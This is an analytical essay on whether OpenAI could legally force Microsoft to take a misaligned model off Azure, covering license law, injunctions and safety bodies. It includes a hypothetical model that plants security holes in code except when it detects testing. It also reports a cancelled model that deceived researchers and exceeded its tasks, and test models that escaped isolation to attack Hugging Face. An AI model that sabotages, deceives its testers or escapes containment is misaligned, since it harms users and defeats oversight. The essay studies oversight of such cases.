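OpenAI's announcement said that with a large partner it typically relies on a custom contract, partly to make sure the partner's product "provides for safety at scale". Microsoft is its largest partner, so it would be a little surprising if their contract had no safety terms beyond the phrase about guardrails for models built after AGI. But such terms could set standards for filters and monitoring without giving OpenAI any power to recall a model.

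### Microsoft as the licensor

Microsoft now has to make a similar choice about its own models. In November 2026 it announced that companies would be able to license and adapt the weights of its MAI models (Dobler, 2026, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, in the German trade magazine Dr. Web). Customers may run the weights only in Azure.

This restriction has an obvious commercial purpose, since every customer who licenses an MAI model must also rent Microsoft's computers. It also gives Microsoft far more control over MAI models than OpenAI has over GPT models on Azure. If Microsoft found that an MAI model was misaligned and a licensee disagreed, Microsoft could stop the machines running it, even if the licensee had a valid contract and had heavily modified the model. The licensee would then have to go to court to get the model back. If OpenAI wanted a GPT model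 removed from Azure, it might have to go to court itself.

The extent of that control depends on how Microsoft enforces the restriction. If the weights never leave Azure, licensees can't run them elsewhere. If licensees can download the weights and have only promised not to use them on other machines, a determined licensee could break that promise.

OpenAI could have kept the same kind of control by running its models itself on Azure and letting Microsoft resell access. Microsoft was very unlikely to accept that as the basis for Copilot and a multibillion-dollar investment, especially since Nadella was worried about Microsoft becoming the next IBM.

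## Whether the license can be revoked in law

If OpenAI sued to have a model removed from Azure, the judge would start with the contract. Companies can agree to almost any terms for ending a license, and a clause that let OpenAI recall an unsafe model would settle most of the dispute. No clause allowing or ruling out a recall is public. Without a clause allowing one, OpenAI would have to rely on general American law, which tends to favor a licensee that has paid and kept its promises.

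### What the court papers reveal

Microsoft's first license was much narrower than its current one. It came from a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement that OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit arm signed with Microsoft in July 2019. The agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year, and OpenAI could not release that model as open source during that year. These details come from a January 2026 order by Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's lawsuit, which FindLaw published as *Musk v. Altman*. The companies amended the agreement in 2021 and 2023, expanding Microsoft's rights both times.

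A one-year license to a single model has little need for a clause letting the owner revoke it, because the owner can wait for it to expire. The 2019 contract may therefore have had few terms on ending the license. The companies may have kept those terms as the license grew, or rewritten them once billions of dollars were at stake. Gonzalez Rogers had no reason to discuss them, since Musk's claims didn't depend on them. Neither her order nor The Verge's report on the 2019 contract quotes a term on termination, revocation, suspension, governing law or dispute resolution.

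One reported term concerned survival, meaning the rights a party keeps after part of a contract ends. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that before October 2025, Microsoft could have kept using existing models after a declaration of AGI and risked losing only later ones. GeekWire's account of the AGI clause agrees. The October deal superseded this term, but it suggests how the companies thought about models already delivered. If Microsoft would have kept those models even after a declaration of AGI, it would be a little surprising if OpenAI could take them back for a lesser reason.

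In a document given to prospective investors in early 2026, OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates its commercial partnership with us", according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. OpenAI called this a standard legal risk factor, which is probably right. The warning is about Microsoft ending the partnership, not OpenAI ending it, and a company would list that risk whether or not its partner had a contractual right to leave.

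Microsoft may also have a say before OpenAI acts. Nadella's cross-examination at the trial revealed that Microsoft had obtained a right to participate in "major decisions" affecting its commercialisation of OpenAI's technology, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). That wording is broader than the 2019 memo GeekWire described, which listed only corporate matters such as mergers, and recalling a model that Microsoft sells would affect commercialisation. But a right to participate could mean anything from consultation to a veto, and the right may not have survived the 2025 restructuring.

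The governing law is unknown too. OpenAI's main companies are registered in Delaware and operate from California, Microsoft is a Washington company, and large businesses often choose New York law even for contracts with no connection to New York. The choice probably matters less than the missing clauses, since the basic rules on breach are similar in all four states. A clause requiring arbitration would matter more, because the companies would then argue before private arbitrators and the public might never learn of a dispute over a model's safety.

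### A right to revoke, if OpenAI kept one

OpenAI could have reserved a right to revoke the license, or to suspend it for a particular model, when it negotiated the contract. A right to suspend seems more likely. Microsoft could have accepted a narrow clause letting OpenAI pause one model on evidence of serious danger, perhaps with an outside expert to check the evidence, but it would have been far less willing to let OpenAI cancel the whole license.

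OpenAI negotiates exit clauses with large customers. Its contract with Cursor let it end the deal if Cursor changed ownership, and it did so when SpaceX bought Cursor. But Cursor was buying access to a service, while Microsoft was putting up much of the money OpenAI needed to exist. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, Piedmont Exedra reported. Such an investor would resist any clause that let OpenAI take the technology back on its own judgment.

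The companies' public descriptions also suggest that OpenAI cannot revoke the license at will. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that the amended agreement was grounded in "flexibility" and "certainty", and a license revocable at will would give Microsoft very little certainty. But this was a press release, which could easily omit a narrow safety exception.

OpenAI might argue instead that its mission overrides the license. In its 2018 term sheet for its first outside investors, OpenAI stated that its duty to its mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to The Verge's list of exhibits. Microsoft knew about this mission when it invested. But the term sheet governed OpenAI's obligations to investors, which are separate from its obligations to a licensee. OpenAI also assured Microsoft in the 2019 and 2021 agreements that it had the legal authority to sign them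 and that doing so would breach no obligation to anyone else. It repeated the assurance about other obligations in 2023. A judge would be unsympathetic if OpenAI later claimed that its founding purposes had prevented it from granting the license.

The Musk trial ended without a ruling on how far OpenAI's charitable purposes limit its commercial deals. The nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict on May 18, 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

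### Why a paid-for license is hard to take back

If the contract has no clause on revocation, American courts usually let the owner withdraw a free license at any time. They often treat a license as irrevocable if the licensee gave something of value in return.

The leading case on the west coast is *Asset Marketing Systems v. Gagnon* (2008). Kevin Gagnon, a contractor, wrote custom software for a marketing company, which paid him more than $2 million over four years, including $250,000 for custom software and computer classes. When the company ended the relationship, he demanded that it stop using his programs. The two sides had no written license. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, held that Gagnon's conduct had given the company an unlimited, non-exclusive license, because he had written the programs at its request and left them on its computers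 without telling it that its right to use them would end with his contract. The court also held that he could not revoke the license because the company had paid. The judges reasoned that if he could revoke it, the company would have paid for a promise that did not bind him.

Like the marketing company in *Gagnon*, Microsoft asked for the technology, paid for it, and has the files on its own machines. Its license has also been non-exclusive since April 2026, as the one in *Gagnon* was. But the court in *Gagnon* had to infer the terms from the parties' behaviour, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI have a long written contract. If that contract contains a right to revoke, a court will enforce that right however much Microsoft paid.

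OpenAI could object that Microsoft's money bought shares, not a license. The objection has some merit, because an investor might have paid what Microsoft did for the profits alone. For the $1 billion it invested in 2019, Microsoft received an interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm and rights to profits of up to $20 billion. Its 2023 investment of $10 billion came with rights to redeem up to $60 billion, a ceiling that was to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

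The objection probably still fails. Nadella described each deal as having an investment component and a technology component, and Microsoft agreed in the 2019 collaboration agreement to build OpenAI a supercomputer. Microsoft's later concessions also count as consideration. For instance, it gave up exclusivity in an April 2026 amendment that confirmed its license through 2032. Courts ask only whether the parties exchanged something of value, not whether the exchange was fair, so it makes little difference that Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.

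The license's end date also helps Microsoft. When a contract has no fixed term, courts in many states let either side end it on reasonable notice, because they doubt that anyone meant to be bound forever. That rule doesn't apply to Microsoft's license, which runs "through 2032."

### Breach, and the difference between a condition and a promise

Even an irrevocable license can end if the licensee commits a material breach of the contract, which is roughly one that deprives the other side of a substantial part of what it bargained for. Handing OpenAI's weights to a competitor would almost certainly qualify, but late paperwork doesn't. Commercial contracts usually also require the injured party to give notice and allow the licensee time, often 30 or 60 days, to fix the breach and keep its license.

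Microsoft would not commit a material breach just by disagreeing with OpenAI about a model. OpenAI would have to point to a duty that Microsoft had failed to perform, such as testing models, reporting incidents or following OpenAI's safety instructions. The contract is so large, and the companies work together so much, that OpenAI's lawyers could probably find some term Microsoft had neglected. But a court would be suspicious if OpenAI had ignored the lapse for two years and raised it only during a dispute about something else.

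Microsoft could also exceed the license without breaking any promise. If the license covers only running models on Azure and in Microsoft's products, for example, Microsoft would have no permission to give a customer a copy of the weights. Doing so would infringe OpenAI's rights just as it would if someone with no license did it, and OpenAI could ask a court to stop it without first ending the license. But the court's order would cover only the unlicensed use, and selling a GPT model through Foundry is very clearly within the license.

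The two kinds of misconduct can be hard to tell apart, and the usual guide is *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). In that case, the Ninth Circuit considered Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the video game *World of Warcraft*. Blizzard's terms banned such programs. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider lost their permission to run the game, so every copy their computers made while running it infringed Blizzard's copyright.

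The court divided license terms into conditions and covenants. A condition limits the permission itself, so breaking it may infringe copyright. A covenant is a promise about conduct, and breaking it gives the owner only a contract claim. Applying Delaware law, the judges preferred to read an unclear term as a covenant, because a licensee can lose the whole license over a small breach of a condition. They also required the broken term to be connected to a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distributing the work. Otherwise, they pointed out, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement. The court treated the ban on bots as a covenant because cheating at a game is not copying.

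Whether a requirement is a condition of the license or only a promise would matter a great deal to OpenAI. Suppose the contract requires Microsoft to keep safety filters running, and Microsoft switches them off. If the requirement is a condition, Microsoft is running the model without permission, and OpenAI has a strong case for making it stop. If it is a promise, Microsoft still has its license. OpenAI could claim damages, but its losses would be hard to calculate and Microsoft could easily afford to pay them. OpenAI could also ask the judge to order Microsoft to turn the filters back on, but the model would stay on Azure.

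Under the reasoning in *MDY*, a phrase as loose as the October 2025 wording about "appropriate safety guardrails" looks more like a promise than a condition. The full contract may be much clearer. Lawyers typically create a condition with words such as "provided that" or "only for so long as". Even then, OpenAI might have trouble showing the required connection to copyright. Running a model copies its weights into a computer's memory, but starting *World of Warcraft* also copies the game's code into memory, and Blizzard could not establish the connection on that basis.

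### Copyright or trade secret

A more basic uncertainty is whether copyright protects model weights at all. Copyright covers original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because hard work without creativity is not enough for copyright. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a machine cannot be an author.

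A training program automatically adjusts the billions of numbers in a model, called weights, until the model's predictions improve. Nobody at OpenAI writes them, which makes them look more like measurements than like a novel. Copyright also excludes methods and systems, and one could describe the weights as the working parts of a complicated system. However, people choose the training data, design the model and decide which behaviour to reward. OpenAI could also compare the weights to compiled software, which copyright protects even though a machine generates it. The comparison is imperfect, because a compiler translates a program that someone has written, and no human-written version of the weights exists.

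The owner of an American work also generally cannot sue for copyright infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. The Office can handle an urgent application in about a week for an extra fee, but that is a long time in an emergency, and the Office might well question who the author was. OpenAI's code for running the model is ordinary software, so a copyright claim over it would be safer, but Microsoft might be able to replace that code with its own.

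Trade secret law fits model weights better than copyright law does. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't require a human author or a registration. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The weights of GPT models seem to qualify. OpenAI does not lose the secret by sharing it with Microsoft in confidence, and customers who send requests to a model on Azure never see the weights.

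Trade secret law covers use as well as copying. If Microsoft knowingly used the weights in a way that OpenAI had not agreed to, OpenAI could allege misappropriation, even for the kind of breach that could not support a copyright claim in *MDY* because it lacked a connection to copyright. But consent is a complete defense, and OpenAI has agreed to the licensed use for as long as the license lasts. It can't cancel that agreement just by changing its mind. The statute also lets a judge, in exceptional circumstances, allow the use to continue in return for a reasonable royalty. That would be a sensible compromise in a dispute over profits, but useless if the companies disagreed about whether a model is dangerous.

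### If OpenAI went bankrupt

A bankrupt company, or its trustee, can "reject" a contract under which both sides still have duties. The company stops performing, and the other party is left with a claim for damages, which may be worth very little. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company use this power to strip a licensee of its right to a metal-coating technology. Technology companies were alarmed, and in 1988 Congress added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

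Under this section, a licensee whose license is rejected may choose to keep its rights to the intellectual property, as it stood just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the contract's term, as long as it pays any royalties due. The section covers both copyrighted works and trade secrets, so Microsoft would not need to know which a model's weights were. If OpenAI went bankrupt in 2028, Microsoft could apparently run the models it already had through 2032, but it would have no right to new models or technical help.

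OpenAI's creditors therefore couldn't raise money by cancelling Microsoft's license and selling the same rights exclusively to someone else. But if OpenAI's researchers had found a safety flaw shortly before the company went bankrupt, Microsoft could keep the flawed model, OpenAI would have no duty to produce a corrected version, and the people able to produce one might have left.

### An emergency lawsuit over hidden sabotage

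Suppose OpenAI delivered a coding model to Microsoft six months ago. OpenAI's researchers now find that the model occasionally plants security holes in customers' software, but not when it detects a test. OpenAI removes the model from its own products and asks Microsoft to do the same. Microsoft runs its own tests, finds nothing, and keeps selling the model, which breaks no term of the contract. OpenAI asks the federal court in San Francisco to order Microsoft to stop immediately.

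An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is never automatic, even for an owner who has proved infringement. The Supreme Court settled this in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which a small company had shown that eBay infringed its patent on online sales. To get a permanent injunction, an owner must show that:

- it has suffered irreparable harm
- money would not be adequate compensation
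- the hardship to each side favours an injunction
- an injunction would not harm the public interest

OpenAI cannot wait for a final judgment, so it would need a preliminary injunction, which has a slightly different test from a permanent one. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that it would probably win the case and that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. The judge must also consider the balance of hardships and the public interest.

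OpenAI would have the most trouble showing that it is likely to win. However dangerous the model is, OpenAI needs a legal right that Microsoft is violating, and on these facts it is hard to name one. Because Microsoft has a license and has kept its promises, it is not infringing copyright, misusing a trade secret or breaching the contract. OpenAI could argue that Microsoft is violating the duty of good faith, which is part of every contract, by ignoring evidence of sabotage. But courts seldom use that duty to take away a right that the contract expressly grants, and Microsoft did run tests.

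An ambiguous safety term in the full contract would considerably improve OpenAI's chances. Courts in the Ninth Circuit can grant a preliminary injunction to a plaintiff who has raised only serious questions about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the plaintiff's favour and the other requirements are met. Hidden sabotage in software used by hospitals and banks could weigh heavily in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI would still need a plausible reading of a specific clause.

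OpenAI has to show irreparable harm to itself. A security breach at a hospital can't be fully undone, but most of the harm would fall on Microsoft's customers. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress received death threats after a film-maker dubbed over her brief performance and put it in an anti-Islamic video. She claimed a copyright in her performance and asked for the video's removal from YouTube. The Ninth Circuit took the threats seriously but ruled against her, partly because copyright exists to protect an author's interest in a work, not an author's safety.

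A copyright or trade secret claim over a misaligned model would have a similar mismatch, because OpenAI would be using ownership law to prevent harm unrelated to ownership. OpenAI could answer that its own reputation would suffer, since customers would blame it for sabotage by an OpenAI model wherever they had bought it. Courts accept reputational damage as irreparable if there is evidence for it, so this is probably OpenAI's best argument on harm.

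Evidence about the model would pose problems for both companies. An unsafe model that behaves well when tested would still pass many of Microsoft's tests, so clean results would be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. OpenAI would need to show the judge real examples of sabotage and explain why they were not ordinary bugs, which are common in AI-written code. That might require revealing confidential details of how it trained the model. The judge could keep those details private and appoint a neutral expert, but finding one who worked for neither company nor a competitor would take time.

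Microsoft's best reply is that it paid for a license through 2032 and has broken no term, and that OpenAI is asking the court to add a recall clause the two companies never agreed to. Microsoft could also argue that OpenAI had the chance to bargain for a right of recall, since both sides had expert lawyers and had rewritten the contract several times, most recently in 2026, when the risk of misaligned models was well known.

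Microsoft would also question whether OpenAI's motives were commercial, and its lawyers could demand OpenAI's internal messages about the decision. Even if OpenAI's safety concerns were sincere, one careless message about winning back Azure's customers could badly damage its argument. In the Musk case, Gonzalez Rogers quoted private notes in which Brockman had written in 2017 that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

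To show hardship, Microsoft could describe the disruption to businesses that had built the model into their software. Nadella's claim that Microsoft's own products can swap one model for another would weaken that argument, and money can compensate Microsoft for lost sales. Federal rules generally require a plaintiff to put up security before it gets a preliminary injunction, to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. For a popular model on Azure the sum could be very large, and OpenAI would have to decide how much it was willing to put up to act on its safety finding.

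On the facts as given, OpenAI would probably lose because it has no legal right to revoke the license, even if the court accepted that the model was dangerous. A worried judge might still press the companies to agree on a temporary measure, such as warning customers or pausing the riskiest uses while an expert examined the model. Proof that the model had already sabotaged real customers would make that much more likely, and would also give Microsoft strong reasons of its own to switch the model off.

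Speed would be a problem even with a good case. The table gives rough times for a federal lawsuit.

| Stage | Likely time after OpenAI asks | What OpenAI could get |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | A few days | A halt of about two weeks, which the judge can extend |
| Preliminary injunction | A few weeks to three months | A halt until the trial ends |
| Final judgment | One to two years or more | A permanent order |

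Musk's lawsuit is a useful benchmark because it involved the same companies and also began with a request for urgent relief. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that he asked in December 2024 for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Fortune's *Judge denies Elon Musk request block OpenAI for profit conversion* (2025) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused about three months later, in early March 2025, because he had not shown that he was likely to succeed on the merits. She offered him a fast trial that autumn and thought the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. The jury heard the first part in spring 2026, about 20 months after Musk sued.

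A judge would act faster in a case about a model that was sabotaging software than in one about a corporate reorganisation. An arbitration clause wouldn't necessarily cause delay, because the main American arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within about a day, and courts can often grant temporary relief while an arbitration is pending. OpenAI would also have to act quickly, because if it had known about the sabotage for two months before it sued, Microsoft would dispute that the matter was an emergency. If OpenAI failed to get an early order, the model could stay on Azure for a year or two while the case continued, and by then Microsoft might have retired it anyway.

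A successful lawsuit could stop Microsoft from running the model long before it forced Microsoft to delete the weights. The order would have to describe exactly what Microsoft must stop doing, so OpenAI's lawyers would need to ask that it name fine-tuned versions and Microsoft's own modified copies. Both companies would also have to preserve evidence during the case. The disputed weights would be the most important evidence, so Microsoft would have to keep at least one copy of the model until the judge allowed its deletion.

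## Safety bodies and regulators that could stop a model

A court could only enforce rights that OpenAI already has against Microsoft. In principle, a safety body in either company or in government might order a dangerous model off Azure without anyone proving a breach of contract. On the public record, however, none has clear authority to make Microsoft switch off an OpenAI model already running there. The European Commission comes closest, but it would address its request to OpenAI, and only for the EU.

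| Body | What it may order | Whom it binds | Does it reach a deployed model? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | Reviews before release; power to block unclear | Microsoft and OpenAI | Only if a new use triggers a review | Reviewed GPT-4 and other models |
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Safety measures, including a halt to a release | OpenAI | Probably at OpenAI, but not at Microsoft | Two formal requests for delay |
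| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Nothing directly, but they can sue | OpenAI | Only through OpenAI | Negotiated terms in 2025 |
| Microsoft's executive officers | A pause in development and deployment | Microsoft | Yes, if the framework covers the model | None known |
| European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU | The model's provider | Yes | None known |
| California and New York, under their AI laws | No recall; the states can seek fines | The model's developer | No | None known |

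### The joint board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a 2023 account of its AI safety policies. The board's processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and the board examined any model that reached one before its first release or "downstream deployment". Microsoft wrote that the process focused on safety and alignment, and that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through it.

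The phrase "downstream deployment" might mean that the board reviewed some models again after launch, for example if Microsoft wanted to build a model it already sold on Azure into a new version of Copilot. But Microsoft described no procedure for withdrawing a model from use. It also didn't say how many members each company had or how the board broke ties. If the companies had equal numbers, the board would deadlock over a model that OpenAI considered misaligned and Microsoft considered safe.

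In November 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on the public in India, and users were already complaining about its behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. After the worldwide launch in February 2023, Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not initially disclosed the Indian test. An April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

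Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told The New York Times much the same in 2024. He added that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning of the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, then acknowledged doing so without a prior review.

OpenAI's warnings apparently went beyond India. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased model into Bing at all. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and when long conversations made it erratic, Microsoft kept it running but limited conversations to five turns.

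No other known case comes as close to the dispute over a misaligned model. OpenAI thought a model was not ready. Microsoft disagreed, and could act on its own view because it had the weights. But OpenAI seems only to have given advice. There is no report that it invoked a contractual right or threatened to withhold anything, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had. An erratic search assistant was also much less dangerous than a model that sabotages software.

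*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports on Murati's video deposition in the Musk trial. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Peters calls it the company's board, so Murati may have meant an internal body, though the joint board has the same name. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in 2023. Microsoft, which had run that test, faced no known penalty.

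It is uncertain whether the joint board still exists. Neither company has announced its closure, but it isn't mentioned in the published terms of October 2025 and April 2026 or in Microsoft's safety framework of February 2026. The framework leaves the final decision on deployment to Microsoft's own executives. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, so her testimony is about an earlier period. There seems to be no public sign of board activity since then, and OpenAI could not safely count on the board in a dispute today.

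### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's own safety body has firmer legal foundations. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, has a Safety and Security Committee drawn from its board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In October 2025 OpenAI made several commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing the company's restructuring.

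The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the committee authority to require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do this even if a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The list of commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has almost the same wording. Neither document mentions Microsoft or the recall of a model.

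The committee could probably make OpenAI remove a model from ChatGPT and from OpenAI's own API, because the committee oversees "deployment" as well as development and its power to require safety measures is open-ended. However, halting a release most naturally means stopping a launch that has not happened yet, and the phrase "up to and including" suggests that a halt is the most drastic measure the committee can order.

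The committee also has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI and its nonprofit were to set out this right in a contract, which they haven't published. The right is most useful against something OpenAI is about to do. For example, the committee might block OpenAI from sending Microsoft the weights of a new model, although OpenAI could then be in breach of its license agreement. Microsoft's continued use of weights it already has is not an action by OpenAI, so the approval right probably doesn't cover it.

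The committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and OpenAI does not control Microsoft. The memorandum also applies only to its parties and does not change their rights in other transactions. The committee could presumably tell OpenAI to warn customers, go to court or ask Microsoft to stop, but it could not give OpenAI a right against Microsoft that the license doesn't contain.

One of the commitments would still matter in a dispute. On safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of its shareholders, of which Microsoft is one of the largest. A director would break this rule by opposing the withdrawal of a dangerous model to protect the value of Microsoft's stake or OpenAI's sales.

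The committee has used its authority to request delays, but not to recall anything. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who have criticised the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or what worried the committee.

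In September 2026, OpenAI also decided not to release a model because of its behaviour. It had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and done things beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026).

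This was roughly the kind of misalignment finding that matters here, and OpenAI gave up a major product because of it. It is not known whether the committee took part in the decision or whether Microsoft already had the weights. If OpenAI had found the same behaviour two months after the launch, Microsoft would have been selling the model, and OpenAI could not have solved the problem by cancelling an announcement.

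### How much the committee can see

A committee can act only on what it knows, and events in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about how much it would know. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

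OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but hasn't said whether anyone told it about earlier escapes. The models involved were running on OpenAI's own systems. The committee would be even less likely to hear about misbehaviour on Azure, where OpenAI can't see customers' requests.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to play down the committee, but his answer was odd given what OpenAI had promised the two states only months earlier.

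Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who would check a commercial decision may have helped make it. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked what would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft also did not look for safety experts when it vetted candidates for OpenAI's board in 2023. Nadella testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he didn't think safety was the challenge, Luciano-Adams reported.

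The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favour quick releases. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The concern is reasonable, although a serious accident with a dangerous model would probably lower the share price.

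OpenAI has since strengthened the committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He will observe the company's board without a vote, which apparently meets a commitment to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. If OpenAI's researchers reported that a model was misaligned, the committee would now have a member well able to question the evidence, and Microsoft might find the committee's conclusions harder to dismiss.

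### What the attorneys general could enforce

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the office considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be all of humanity.

Neither official has a published power to order a model off the market. If OpenAI broke its commitments, California could take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. Under that reading, a state could enforce a duty of the nonprofit's directors. The reading comes from advocates of strong oversight, and no court has tested it.

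The agreements give the states information. OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority. It must also provide the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, so at least one outside office should have a copy. Senior executives are available to meet California's lawyers every quarter, so state officials might learn about a dispute over a model on Azure well before the public does.

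The attorneys general would be most useful if OpenAI were reluctant to act. In a dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI would already want to withdraw the model, and a state lawsuit against OpenAI would not help it do so. Microsoft signed neither agreement. The states could sue it under other laws, such as consumer protection laws, but they would need evidence that it had misled or harmed someone.

As of September 2026, neither attorney general's office appears to have gone to court over the commitments. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. The attorneys general have not publicly reached that conclusion.

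### Whether Microsoft's framework covers GPT models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out the company's own procedure for stopping a model. Staff first test advanced models for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, that tend to come before dangerous ones. A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment, which rates its risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must bring a high or critical risk down to medium or below before deployment. If it can't, it has committed to "pause development and deployment" until it can.

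Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision to deploy. The framework also covers models already in use, because Microsoft repeats the first tests at least every six months and promises to investigate serious incidents that it "or others" identify. OpenAI could report concerns through the channel open to outsiders, but Microsoft would decide whether a report justified a pause.

The framework probably doesn't apply to most of OpenAI's models. It never mentions OpenAI, and it twice gives its scope as "first party frontier model development at Microsoft", which means models that Microsoft builds. It covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. This rule would be unnecessary if the framework already covered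 every outside model that Microsoft sells.

Some evidence supports a broader reading. The first round of tests covers "any model" that falls under frontier AI laws such as the EU's, and the largest GPT models presumably do. Microsoft's general AI governance program also applies to models it deploys, so Microsoft must review GPT models in some way. But the commitment to pause is in the frontier framework, and fine-tuning a GPT model to work in Excel would almost certainly use far too little computing to bring the model under that framework.

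Even if the framework applied, it would be poorly suited to handling misalignment. Microsoft added "loss of control" to its list of risks in February 2026, defining it as a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance by deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct it or shut it down. Microsoft has set detailed risk levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but none for loss of control, which it is still researching. A model that secretly put security flaws into customers' code might not reach the cyberattack threshold either, because that threshold measures how much a model helps human attackers.

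There is no public record of Microsoft pausing any model under the framework. If Microsoft's executives shared OpenAI's concern about a model, they could stop selling it without OpenAI's involvement, but OpenAI could not use the framework to force them to stop.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". GPT models qualify as general-purpose because they can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission can also ask for less drastic measures, such as steps to reduce a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

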